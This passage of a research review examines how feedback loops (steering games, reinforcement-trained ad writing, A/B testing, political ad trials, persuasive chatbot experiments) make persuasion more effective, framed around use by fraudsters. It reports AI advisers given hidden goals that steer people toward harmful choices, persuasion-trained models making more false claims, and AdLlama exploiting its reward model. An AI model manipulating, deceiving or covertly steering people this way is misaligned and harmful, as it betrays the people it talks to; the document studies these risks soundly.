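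The program still had to place 25 rewards on the other option. It put many of them on trials where the favoured option also carried a reward, because a player following the pattern would almost certainly choose the favoured option. Players saw only the result of the option they chose, so they never learned what they had missed. When they did try the other option, they often found nothing, which made them less likely to try it again. Any rewards left over had to go into the final trials, where players still willing to explore could find them. Anyone with the full log could look for this kind of timing.

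RaCaS players collected about 25 of the 50 rewards on average, no more than they would have got by clicking at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly collected 28, and the rest collected 24.6. Under the other entries, the same two groups collected 30.6 and 28.6. Being steered by RaCaS cost a typical player roughly three to five cents, depending on the comparison.

The results of the other adaptive entries bear on whether feedback helps without a good understanding of people. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues support their statement that RaCaS beat every other entry by comparing it with the best fixed schedule, so that schedule was probably the runner-up. If it was, all the other adaptive programs did worse than a sequence that did not respond to the player's choices, and feedback gave no advantage to most of the teams that used it.

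The competition's organisers, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, concluded in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) that designs based on quantitative models of choice were the most successful. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that the winning design used CATIE and did significantly better than those based on Q-learning or intuition. The organisers' conclusion appears to concern the fixed track, so it may be compatible with the success of RaCaS, which grew out of an intuition. If so, a precise model produced the best plan for players in general, and a program based on a rough idea about people did better still when it could react to each player.

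Even this comparison does not fully isolate the effect of feedback, because RaCaS also differed from the best fixed schedule in its central idea. A stricter test, which psychologists call a yoked control, would record the rewards that RaCaS placed for one player and replay the same sequence to another. The second player would meet much the same pattern, but it would not stop when they strayed, and the hidden rewards would not match their own habits. Over many such pairs, any average difference in behaviour between the first and second players would be due to the feedback.

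The adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues, a neural network trained on hundreds of people's choices, also reached 70% in this game, with different players. It did no better than hand-written rules that the designers had refined on their own colleagues. An operator may therefore need some insight into people, but not necessarily a sophisticated model of them.

### How far the results carry over to persuasion and fraud

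People clicking for a cent at a time have little reason to think hard, and players of the two-option game had no reason beforehand to prefer either option. Steering a choice between two such options is much easier than persuading someone to hand over their savings. Neither Dezfouli and colleagues nor the competition's organisers varied the stakes, so their results cannot show whether players would have been harder to steer at $100 a click.

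The games also give the program unusually good feedback on its results. It observes 100 choices in one short session, and each is the behaviour it is meant to change. A romance-baiting operator has much vaguer signs to go on until the victim pays. The program also has only four options on each trial, because it can place a reward on one choice, the other, both or neither, whereas a reply in a conversation can be almost any text. There is therefore much more to learn about which replies work, although a language model starts with far more knowledge of people than a network trained on 484 players.

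In other ways, steering people is easier in fraud than in these games, because a fraudster doesn't have to make both options equally rewarding and can lie about what each one offers. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues consider their 69.8% a lower bound on what RaCaS could achieve, because they chose many of its parameters arbitrarily and better values might steer people further. That is plausible for the same game, but they accept that the effect may shrink in more complex situations.

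Research on nudges, small changes in how choices are presented, gives a reason to expect smaller effects than the 1.16 standard deviations found for RaCaS. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found an average effect of only 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a typical nudge changes one detail of a decision, while RaCaS controlled everything the players learned about their options for 100 choices in a row.

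Control over what the target sees may matter more than the size of the stakes. In the trivia experiment, teams saw the correct answer after every round and gave the lying assistant less and less influence, though by then they had already lost points because of it. In the two-option game, players could not find out what rewards they had missed. The operator of a fake investment site would have similar control, at least until the target tried to withdraw money or asked someone else for advice. Musaffar and colleagues think their own attack would be largely ineffective outside the laboratory, because it needs immediate and accurate information about who was right, which real decisions rarely provide.

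AI systems can also steer people in conversations about more familiar decisions. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and Liu, 2025) reports a trial with 233 people. When the conversation was about financial choices, 62.3% of those who talked to a manipulative AI agent shifted towards harmful options, compared with 35.8% of those who talked to a neutral one. Because both groups had a conversation, the difference reflects the agents' goals, not their ability to use feedback.

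## Field experiments in marketing and political campaigns

Advertisers and political campaigns test ordinary messages on very large numbers of people, most of whom do not know they are part of an experiment. They can therefore measure effects far smaller than those in the laboratory games. The experiments below did not involve fraud, but they used the same methods as a campaign or training loop, with clicks, purchases or voting intentions as the outcome signal.

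### Training a model on past clicks

Meta has run a large field test of a language model trained on people's responses. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, which rewrites advertisements for businesses on Facebook. An advertiser enters a text, such as an invitation to visit a bookshop, and the model suggests variations. The advertiser chooses up to five versions to run, and Meta's delivery system shows the best-performing ones more often.

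Meta already had suitable training data, because many advertisers had written several versions of an advertisement by hand and let Facebook test them. The researchers collected about 7 million pairs of advertisements that differed only in their main text. For each pair, they recorded which version had the higher click-through rate, the share of views that led to a click. They used these pairs to train a reward model, which gives each text a score r. The scores translate into a probability:

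P(text 1 gets the higher click-through rate) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two texts with equal scores are equally likely to win, and a text that scores one point higher than its rival has a 73% chance of winning. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded winners as closely as possible.

The reward model picked the winner in about 57% of pairs it had not seen before, slightly better than chance. However, the records are noisy. Suppose one text has a true click-through rate of 3.3% and another 3%. If each gets 2,000 views, the minimum for inclusion in the data, even a judge that always picked the better text would agree with the recorded winner only about 70% of the time.

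The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write texts that maximise, on average,

score − β × (drift from the starting model) − α × (length)

where β and α set the strength of the two penalties. The first penalty keeps the model's writing close to that of the starting model, and the second stops it from earning higher scores with ever longer texts. Even so, when training went on too long, the scores kept rising while the texts became irrelevant or repetitive, probably because the model had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The team therefore chose an earlier version of the model, using a second reward model trained on different data and a small number of human ratings. A fraudster who trained a model this way would need a similar check.

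From February to April 2024, the researchers randomly gave 34,849 advertisers in the United States either AdLlama or a comparison model. Both models started from the same small version of Llama 2 and were trained to imitate a curated set of advertisements, but only AdLlama was then trained on clicks. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations over ten weeks. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama, rising from about 3.1% to 3.3%, or two more clicks per thousand views. If the models were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise about 3% of the time (p = 0.0296). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be trivial or twice the estimate.

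Since the two models differed only in the last stage of training, the test isolates the effect of giving advertisers a model trained on clicks. Some of the extra clicks may come from a second feedback loop, Meta's delivery system, rather than from better writing. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations but about the same number of advertisements, which gave the system more versions to choose from. But advertisers were also free to ignore the model's suggestions, so the effect of the AI-written texts may be larger than the measured average.

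Jiang and colleagues used clicks because purchases were too rare to give a clear signal, but the Save the Children campaign showed that the version with more clicks does not always raise more money. AdLlama learned only from past data and did not update during the ten-week experiment, so the 6.7% gain reflects one round of learning. The researchers suggest feeding the results of AdLlama's own advertisements back into training so that it could try formats human advertisers had never used. Live results would probably add to the gain, because predictions from past data can be badly wrong, as Meta's were in the email experiment by Lee and colleagues.

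### How often tests find an improvement

*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collects the success rates of new ideas in A/B tests at several large companies and calculates how many of the apparent successes are likely to be false. The table gives the false share for tests with an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement and for tests with a 20% chance.

| Company | Ideas that succeed | False wins, strong tests | False wins, weak tests |
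|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are real improvements. Strong tests find 80 of them. Of the other 900 ideas, 2.5% look like improvements by chance, which adds about 22 false wins. Weak tests find only 20 of the real improvements but also produce about 22 false wins, so more than half of the apparent successes are false. An operator who runs small tests can therefore see a steady run of wins while hardly improving.

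The real improvements are usually small. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) report in *Power Analysis is Essential* that changes typically had effects below 1%, and rarely above 2% or 3%, in the thousands of experiments they have reviewed. At Airbnb, 250 tests of the search function over a year and a half raised bookings by 6% in total. The average successful test added 0.3%, so about 20 successes were enough to produce the gain.

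The same article describes a large effect that bigger tests did not reproduce. In 2023, Biswas, Abell and Chacko reported that rounding the corners of a website's buttons raised clicks by 55%, based on 919 visits. Kohavi and his co-authors repeated the test on three websites with more than 7 million users and found increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none statistically significant. They attribute the original figure to the winner's curse. Reports of very large gains from an AI system that optimises messages deserve the same suspicion if they rest on a few hundred people.

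A few large successes can account for most of the value of testing. In *A/B Testing*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) analysed 1,466 experiments on the search engine Bing, with an average of 19 million users each. Their main measure was the share of searches in which users found what they were looking for. The average change was 0.001% and the middle half of the results spanned 0.036 percentage points, but the best result was a gain of 1.5%. According to the newsletter article *The inequality of A/B testing*, the researchers attributed 74.8% of Bing's past gains to the best 2% of ideas.

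The earlier calculations assumed that the versions' true effects follow a bell curve, in which case the best of a hundred versions is only about 1.6 times as far above average as the best of ten. If rare successes are as extreme as Azevedo and colleagues estimate for Bing's main measure, the best of a hundred would typically be about seven times as far above average as the best of ten. It is then better to test many ideas on fewer people each, because a very large improvement shows up even in a small test. The researchers recommend this for Bing.

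It is unclear whether messages follow the same pattern, though a fraudster who can generate text cheaply would benefit greatly if they did. Bing was testing changes to a search engine, and a hundred rewordings of one appeal probably differ much less from one another than a hundred changes to a complex product.

### Tests of political advertisements

American election campaigns provide better evidence about messages, because many campaigns test their advertisements on voters before paying to broadcast them. The testing company Swayable gave political scientists its complete archive of these tests from the 2018 and 2020 elections, so campaigns could not hold back disappointing results. The archive covers 146 experiments and 617 videos by Democratic and other left-leaning organisations. In each experiment, people recruited online watched either a campaign advertisement or an unrelated video,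 such as a warning about smoking, and then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate.

The average advertisement raised support by 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 races. In 2020, the average effect was 0.8 points in the presidential race and 1.2 points in the others. Excluding variation due to chance, the standard deviation of the advertisements' effects was 1.5 points in 2018, and in 2020 it was 0.3 points in the presidential race and 0.5 points in the others. The standard deviation was, on average, about half the mean effect. Advertisements that are 50% better than average are therefore fairly common, although the difference is tiny for any one viewer.

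Campaigns have reason to test advertisements because the better ones are hard to recognise in advance. Research assistants rated the videos on features that academics and campaign consultants consider important, including tone, emotion, use of facts and who delivers the message. Of 39 comparisons across the elections, only one gave a consistent and statistically significant result. In 2020, pushier advertisements made people like the candidate more but had no consistent effect on voting intentions. Features that predicted success in 2018 did not do so in 2020.

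This is a good argument for feedback, because a campaign could not have worked out which video to choose from general theories of persuasion or the last election's results. It also suggests a weakness of training loops, since a reward model trained on one election might be a poor guide to the next, whereas a campaign that tests its current advertisements learns what works now. However, results seem to last for some months, since policy advertisements that did well in a first test also tended to do well when researchers retested them six months later.

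The return on testing depends on how much the advertisements vary. One simulation based on the archive assumed that television advertising without testing costs $200 per vote. For campaigns with media budgets between $500,000 and $5 million, the best share of the budget to spend on producing and testing alternative advertisements was about 10% to 13%. It would have been zero if the advertisements had hardly differed from one another.

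The selection formula gives a rough estimate of the gain from testing. Suppose a campaign has $1 million and tests five advertisements, with two-thirds of the variation in measured effects due to real differences. It can expect the advertisement that tests best to be 0.51 × 0.82 × 1.16, or about 49%, more persuasive than the average one. If testing takes 12% of the budget, the campaign wins about 6,500 votes with the remaining $880,000, compared with 5,000 if it had spent the full budget without testing. The cost per vote falls from $200 to about $153. Richer campaigns gain more because they can afford more testing, and in the simulation they spent about $50 less per vote than small campaigns.

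All of these figures assume that an advertisement that does twice as well in a survey also does twice as well in an election. The researchers knew of no direct test of this assumption, and respondents gave their answers right after watching. Kalla and Broockman examined 49 field experiments and found that in general elections between a Republican and a Democrat, campaign contact almost never persuaded meaningful numbers of people. If the average effect is close to zero, an advertisement that is 50% better than average still persuades very few people.

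The two sets of findings are compatible. A campaign that spends $1 million to win 5,000 votes has failed to persuade nearly everyone who saw its advertisements, and testing can make it considerably more efficient without changing that.

Campaigns seem to find the tests worth buying. Swayable tested advertisements in 6 of 30 closely contested House races in 2018 and in 20 of 36 in 2022. *Six insights for building winning campaigns in 2026* reports that Swayable ran tests for the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025. It also reports that the best 10% of advertisements can persuade people whatever the topic. Unless Swayable corrected for the winner's curse, this result overstates how persuasive those advertisements are.

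### Advertisers who keep adjusting

In the tests described so far, researchers or specialist companies did the measuring. *Learning, Sophistication, and the Returns to Advertising* (Tadelis, Hooton and colleagues, 2023) examines whether ordinary advertisers on Facebook and Instagram learn from their own results. The experiment covered more than 700,000 campaigns by over 200,000 advertisers in the United States. For each campaign, the researchers withheld the advertisements from a small share of the target audience and compared that group's purchases with everyone else's. Because the group was chosen at random, the difference shows the effect of the advertising.

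Each dollar spent on advertising brought in $3.31 in revenue on average, and the number of purchases rose by 25%. (A shop selling real goods would need a margin of about 30% to break even on this, while a fake shop that ships nothing could keep almost all the revenue.) Returns varied widely between advertisers, and those with above-average experience, measured by past spending, number of advertisements run or account age, did 22% to 122% better than the rest.

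Experience was associated with higher returns among advertisers who kept updating their campaigns, but not among those who ran campaigns for years without changing them. If Meta's algorithms had simply become better at serving long-standing advertisers, both groups should have benefited. Active advertisers also gained more from their activity if they collected more data about their customers' behaviour. One would expect this pattern if people were carrying out the update step in a campaign loop.

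This evidence is weaker than the $3.31 figure because nobody randomly assigned advertisers to update their campaigns or leave them alone. Companies with good products or capable managers may both pay more attention to their advertising and sell more. Unsuccessful advertisers may also give up early, so the experienced group would contain mostly companies that were good at advertising from the start. The results are consistent with learning from feedback, but the 122% is not an estimate of what feedback adds. Several of the researchers also worked at Meta and owned its shares, and Meta profits if businesses believe that advertising pays and that they should keep adjusting it.

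### When each version reaches different people

Businesses often compare advertisements with the A/B testing tools that advertising platforms provide. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) explains how these tools can mislead. Even during a test, the platform's algorithm targets the users most likely to respond to each advertisement, so the two versions reach different kinds of people, a problem known as divergent delivery. The difference in click rates then reflects both the content of the advertisements and their audiences.

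Suppose a platform tests two charity appeals. Frequent clickers click on either appeal 6% of the time, and other users click on either one 2% of the time. If the algorithm sends the first appeal to an audience with 70% frequent clickers and the second to an audience with 30%, the first gets a click rate of 4.8% and the second 3.2%. The first appeal seems to be 50% better, although each kind of user responds to both in the same way. Running the test for longer would measure this misleading difference more precisely but would not remove it.

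Braun and Schwartz demonstrated divergent delivery in their own test on a major platform. It probably also affected a Google Ads comparison in the research on rounded buttons. Google Ads was meant to show the two designs equally often, but the square one received 83,331 views and the rounded one 65,495, a gap far too large to be due to chance. *On the Persistent Mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B Tests* (2025) reviews 133 published studies that used platform tools and finds that most were wrongly presented as randomised experiments.

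The problem is more serious for researchers than for someone who only wants results. An advertiser who stays on the same platform will get the algorithm's choice of audience along with the text, so the version with more clicks in the test may well be the right one to run. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025), which summarises the research by Braun and Schwartz, similarly objects to presenting the results as if they came from balanced experiments, but not to using the tests. A fraudster could profit from a platform test without learning why one version did better, but the winning text might not do as well in email, where no algorithm selects the readers.

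Divergent delivery may also have affected AdLlama's training. The advertisements in each pair had the same targeting criteria, but Meta's system could have shown them to different people within the target group. If so, the reward model learned partly which texts persuade people to click and partly which texts the algorithm sends to frequent clickers. The final test is still a fair comparison of the two language models, because Jiang and colleagues randomly assigned advertisers to one model or the other, but the extra clicks may come from both better texts and better-matched audiences. Swayable's experiments avoid this problem by assigning viewers to different videos.

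### Small gains at large scale

The gains from these loops are small, which is an obvious objection to worrying about them. AdLlama produced two more clicks per thousand views, and most A/B tests show no improvement. Feedback makes very little difference to the chance that an individual who sees an advertisement will respond.

For the operator, however, small differences add up over a large audience. Two more clicks per thousand views become 200,000 more clicks over 100 million views. Small differences can also have a large effect on profit. If a business spends $94 to earn $100, a 6.7% increase in revenue at the same cost raises its profit from $6 to $12.70. An operation that was losing money might start to pay for itself, and could then expand. This assumes that the extra clicks lead to purchases at the usual rate, which the AdLlama test did not measure.

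Repetition could matter even more, since ten successive gains of 6.7% would increase clicks by about 91%. But the archives give little reason to expect such a run from a well-developed system, because Airbnb needed 250 tests to gain 6% in total. A new operation with clumsy messages might improve quickly at first and then slow down.

Operators who already have a large audience also have an advantage, because they can detect smaller effects. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that a website would need more than 500,000 users per version to detect a 2% relative improvement in the click rate of the original rounded-button study. A fraudster who contacts a few thousand people could detect only large differences. A small operation could still benefit from results that others had collected, just as advertisers who received AdLlama benefited from other businesses' clicks.

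Feedback may also be more useful to someone willing to deceive than results from legitimate advertising suggest. Meta reviews advertisements against its policies, and most companies have a reputation to protect, so legitimate advertisers choose from a limited range of messages. A fraudster can promise impossible returns or invent an emergency. If such messages vary more in their effects than honest ones do, a fraudster gains more from testing them.

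## Experiments with persuasive conversational AI

A chatbot can read each reply before it writes its next message, so experiments on persuasive chatbots nearly always contain a conversation loop. They seldom measure the loop's effect, because every participant usually gets a chatbot that can read replies, and the experiment varies something else, such as the model, its instructions or its goal. Some experiments also contain a training loop or a campaign loop, whose effects are easier to isolate.

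### A reward model trained on changes of opinion

The largest experiments, published by Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science* in December 2025, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. The persuasive effect is the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

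The researchers used the early conversations, along with the opinion change recorded in each, to train models for the later ones. They first trained models to imitate the chatbot's writing in about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. They also built the reward model described earlier, which chose each reply from 12 drafts, or from 20 in the last study.

Participants talked to a small or large Llama model with a reward model, imitation training, both or neither. The reward model raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 percentage points on average. Imitation added 0.3 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The winner's curse is a likely reason imitation added so little. Some of the most persuasive conversations must have succeeded because the person was easy to persuade, so a model that copies them also copies habits that did not affect the result. The reward model,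 by contrast, learned from both successful and failed conversations.

Because participants were randomly assigned to chatbots with or without the reward model, the 2.3 points are a fair estimate of what one round of a training loop added. The researchers estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds only 1.6 points. However, the ordinary chatbot sent its first draft, while the other sent the one the reward model rated best out of at least 12. A judge with no training on opinion data might also have picked better replies than chance would, and the experiment didn't include one. The small Llama model caught up with GPT-4o while using a reward model that was itself a version of GPT-4o to choose its replies. An operator who wanted to keep everything on private computers would have to build the reward model from an open model, and the gain might be smaller.

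The researchers suspect that commercial models gained much less because their drafts are so similar that choosing among them makes little difference. The reward model in the study chose among drafts written under the same instructions, and the researchers expect that one could do better by choosing among drafts written under different instructions.

### Better instructions and less accurate claims

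The researchers also randomly assigned each conversation one of eight sets of instructions. The most effective set, which told the model to supply facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Testing eight sets of instructions on real people and keeping the best is a campaign loop. Here it increased persuasion about as much as the reward model did, and it required no training. The winner's curse probably inflates the 10.6-point figure only slightly, because the figure averages results from tens of thousands of conversations.

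Deep canvassing, in which the model draws out and listens to the person's views before it argues, was one of the least effective instructions and did worse than the plain instruction. This counts against the idea that chatbots persuade mainly by listening, although the conversations were short and turns spent on questions left less time for arguments.

Facts seem to matter more. When the researchers compared the instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models, which at that rate would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.3 points of persuasion it added. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from comparing instructions, not from adding a reward model. Still, it suggests that the reward model learned something about persuasion from people's responses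 besides the value of more facts.

As persuasiveness increased, accuracy tended to fall. An automated fact-checker, whose scores agreed closely with those of professionals, rated 81% of the models' claims accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was instructed to supply facts, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 points. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, opinions moved by 15.9 points and nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

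The researchers rewarded only changes of opinion, so nothing in the training discouraged false claims. But the false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When they told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. This may be true only in politics, where there are facts to support either side of most questions. A fraudster collecting for a charity that doesn't exist, by contrast, has no facts about its work to offer.

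### AI against debaters and canvassers

A second set of experiments compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were typing to a person or a machine. Random members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters (four of them world champions) by 8.3, and AI models by about 13. Among people who initially opposed the policy they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

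The researchers selected another group through a tournament in which 1,154 ordinary people tried to change opinions over four rounds. They kept those with the best measured results and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against AI. This is a campaign loop in which people are the versions being tested. The winners moved opinions by 7.2 points, 2.5 more than the random group. This was measured on new targets, so the winner's curse does not inflate the figure. The winners also had more practice, higher pay and four days to prepare. Within each group, persuaders differed by a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If that was also true of the people who entered the tournament, picking the best tenth with a perfect test would have gained only about 1.2 points, and the rest of the 2.5-point difference would have come from practice and pay.

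Both the human debaters and the AI could read replies and adjust, so the contest compares one conversation loop with another and cannot show how much either side gained from adjusting. The researchers came closer to answering that question when they changed each side separately. They coached 43 of the debaters and had them try again, and they slowed down the AI and shortened its messages to match the debaters'.

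| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Effect compared with unrestricted AI, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 |
| Same debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | −4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | −4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 0 |

(The table compares each group with the AI in the same experiment. In the pooled results above, the debaters trail AI by 4.6 points.)

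The restricted AI only tied with the coached debaters. It could still read everything the other person wrote, and its conversations ran for about as many turns as before (6.4 compared with 6.5), but it could no longer send nearly 300 words at once. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their feeling of being understood fell by only 7. Both versions of the AI had the same access to replies, so access to feedback alone cannot explain the 4.2-point difference between them. The difference points to the volume of information as a cause.

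Adaptation may still matter. The restricted AI moved opinions by nearly 10 points, and some of that may come from answering what people said. A 55-word message also leaves less room to answer an objection, so the restriction may have reduced the AI's use of feedback as well as the number of facts it gave. The number of claims doesn't fully explain the results either, since the coached debaters made fewer than five checkable claims per conversation and did as well as an AI that made 12.

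Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why messages with more claims persuade better. Each claim may add a little, a long list may simply look like a strong case, or more claims may raise the chance that one suits the reader. If the third is right, making more claims is a substitute for feedback, as in the earlier example of a charity letter long enough to address both of its readers' doubts. Feedback would then matter most where messages have to be short.

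### Why the coaching is a weak test of feedback

The coaching gave each debater a form of the campaign loop. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters saw how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view and what the AI would have written at any point. They could also practise against the AI. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and they made about 50% more claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant.

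Feedback may still help. The confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 2.5 points, so the true gain could be as large as the reward model's. Each debater also had only around 20 conversations to learn from, while the reward model had 56,283. The study's margins of error imply that the result of a single conversation varied by roughly 20 points for reasons unrelated to the persuader. A debater who saw a gain of 15 points in one conversation and a loss of 5 in another could not tell whether the arguments or the people caused the difference.

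The debaters had little to copy from the best among them, because the researchers could not detect any real difference in skill within the group. They also could not act on the most obvious lesson, which was to write five times as much in less than a second. Because no comparable group returned without coaching, the 1.0-point figure combines the effects of feedback, practice, extra research and familiarity with the task. A better test would give half the debaters their true results and the other half results from somebody else's conversations.

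The researchers published their measurements but withheld most of the transcripts, partly because transcripts labelled with how much each conversation changed the participant's opinion could be used to train persuasive models.

### Donations and lasting effects

People may say they have changed their minds without acting differently. In the last of the 2026 experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to a persuasive AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. A control group talked to an AI about something unrelated. Participants who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to the persuasive AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group.

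The AI had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves, an approach that an earlier experiment had found effective. The result therefore includes the benefit of that earlier testing, as well as a conversation loop on both sides, and the design does not separate the effect of either from the AI's other advantages. The stakes were also very low, because people were donating money the researchers had just given them.

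Hackenburg and colleagues contacted all the participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When given another £1 that they could donate, people who had talked to the AI about the charity did not give detectably more than others. A political campaign needs opinions to last until the election, but a fraudster may need the victim to stay persuaded only until the payment goes through.

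The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) agrees that AI is often at least as persuasive as non-experts in experiments. It finds little systematic evidence that manipulation by AI is widespread in the real world, or more effective there than manipulation by people. The report explains that getting a message to people often costs more than writing it, and that people outside a laboratory have more to lose by being wrong and may hear other points of view. Participants in the 2026 political experiments were paid and typically spent 14 minutes in conversation. People rarely give a stranger's message that much attention, although scammers who begin by befriending their targets try to earn it.

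### Advisers with hidden goals

In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, the AI posed as a helpful adviser while secretly steering people towards a harmful choice. Participants considered an imaginary problem, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a quarrel with a friend. They rated four options, one good and three harmful, before and after at least ten turns of conversation. The manipulative adviser would score 100 points if the person chose a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful one and nothing for the good one. It had the person's personality scores and instructions to reason about their beliefs and emotions before each reply.

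The results for emotional problems were similar to the financial results given earlier. With the manipulative adviser, 42.3% of decisions about emotional problems shifted towards a harmful option, compared with 12.8% with a neutral adviser. A third adviser had the same hidden goal as the manipulative one, plus a list of established psychological tactics, from flattery to false urgency, which it could choose between as the conversation went on. With this adviser, the figures were 41.5% for emotional problems and 59.6% for financial ones, no higher than without the list.

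The trial doesn't isolate the effect of the conversation loop, because all three advisers could read replies. With 233 people divided among six groups, it could also have missed a moderate benefit from the tactics. But the tactics did raise suspicion in the financial scenarios, where 28.9% of participants who met the adviser with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% for the simpler manipulative adviser. A fraudster who watched only the next reply might not notice this suspicion until the target stopped answering.

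Hiding the aim can also weaken the persuasion. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested a chatbot that promoted certain products. The persuasion rate was 55.5% when the products carried a "Sponsored" label and participants knew about the promotion, but 40.7% when the chatbot was told to conceal the promotion. A model that has to seem neutral can't promote a product as forcefully. Here too, every chatbot could respond to the person, and the researchers varied only its instructions.

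### Manipulative language and manipulative success

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports a larger set of experiments at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The experiments measured how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative language and how often it succeeded, in conversations about public policy, investments and food supplements. One version of the model had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative methods, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another had the hidden goal but was told not to deceive. A third group of participants read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to the model.

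In the policy conversations, the version with manipulative instructions used manipulative methods in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other version. Both were more persuasive than the cards on most measures, but they did not differ significantly from each other. The version with manipulative instructions was more effective in a few other tests, such as the investment task, where it did more to strengthen the views people already held.

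One reason a tendency to manipulate doesn't predict success is that the methods don't all work. People changed less in the intended direction when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on their surroundings. Another reason is that the model responds to replies, so it may appeal to fear because the person is already resisting, just as doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients. Appeals to fear would then be correlated with failure even if they helped a little. To find out which methods work, researchers would have to assign them at random instead of letting the model choose.

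The cards are a poor control for feedback because, besides being fixed, they differed from the conversations in length, wording and presentation. Even so, the conversations were not always more persuasive. In the supplement task, the model with only a hidden goal was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. Participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects, so the ability to reply does not make up for weak content.

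### Mixed results on personalisation

Personalisation doesn't need a loop, but it bears on how much a system could gain by learning about someone. The results conflict:

- Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale*, found that messages matched to a reader's psychological profile were more persuasive than messages that were not.
- Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models*, found no significant advantage for political messages that GPT-4 had tailored to their readers.
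- Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found that GPT-4 clearly beat human opponents in short debates when it had personal details about the other person, but not when it lacked them.
- In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point by any method.

Bengio and colleagues summarise the wider literature similarly, with some studies finding an effect of about 3 points and others finding little or none.

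Some of the disagreement comes from what the studies compared. Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people. GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive when it had personal details, and not clearly so without them, but this does not prove that the details made the difference. The studies also gave their models different information. A personality profile might help to sell a product but be of little use in an argument about housing policy.

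The small effect in the 2025 experiments is the most informative about feedback, because the model received the person's own opinion and a written explanation of it, much the same information a first reply would provide. This may have helped so little because the chatbots that weren't given the information could learn it during the conversation. In that case, personalisation should help more in single messages, where the system has no chance to learn. Matz and colleagues' result fits this explanation, but Hackenburg and Margetts's does not. Alternatively, knowing people's reasons may add little once a model has plenty of good arguments.

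### The missing comparison

None of these experiments randomly assigns people to the same chatbot with or without access to their replies while keeping the amount of text equal. No large experiment of this kind seems to have been published, including in 2026. The closest experiments compare a conversation with a fixed text.

*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) controlled the content best, presenting the same five arguments and facts about recycling or public transport as an essay, a chatbot conversation or a text-based game. Afterwards, 79% of the chatbot group said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29% of the essay group. Intention to act rose for 29% of each of these groups. The two groups had only 14 people each, changes were self-reported, and a conversation could last up to 25 minutes. The result gives some support to the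 idea that interaction helps, but the study is far too small to establish this.

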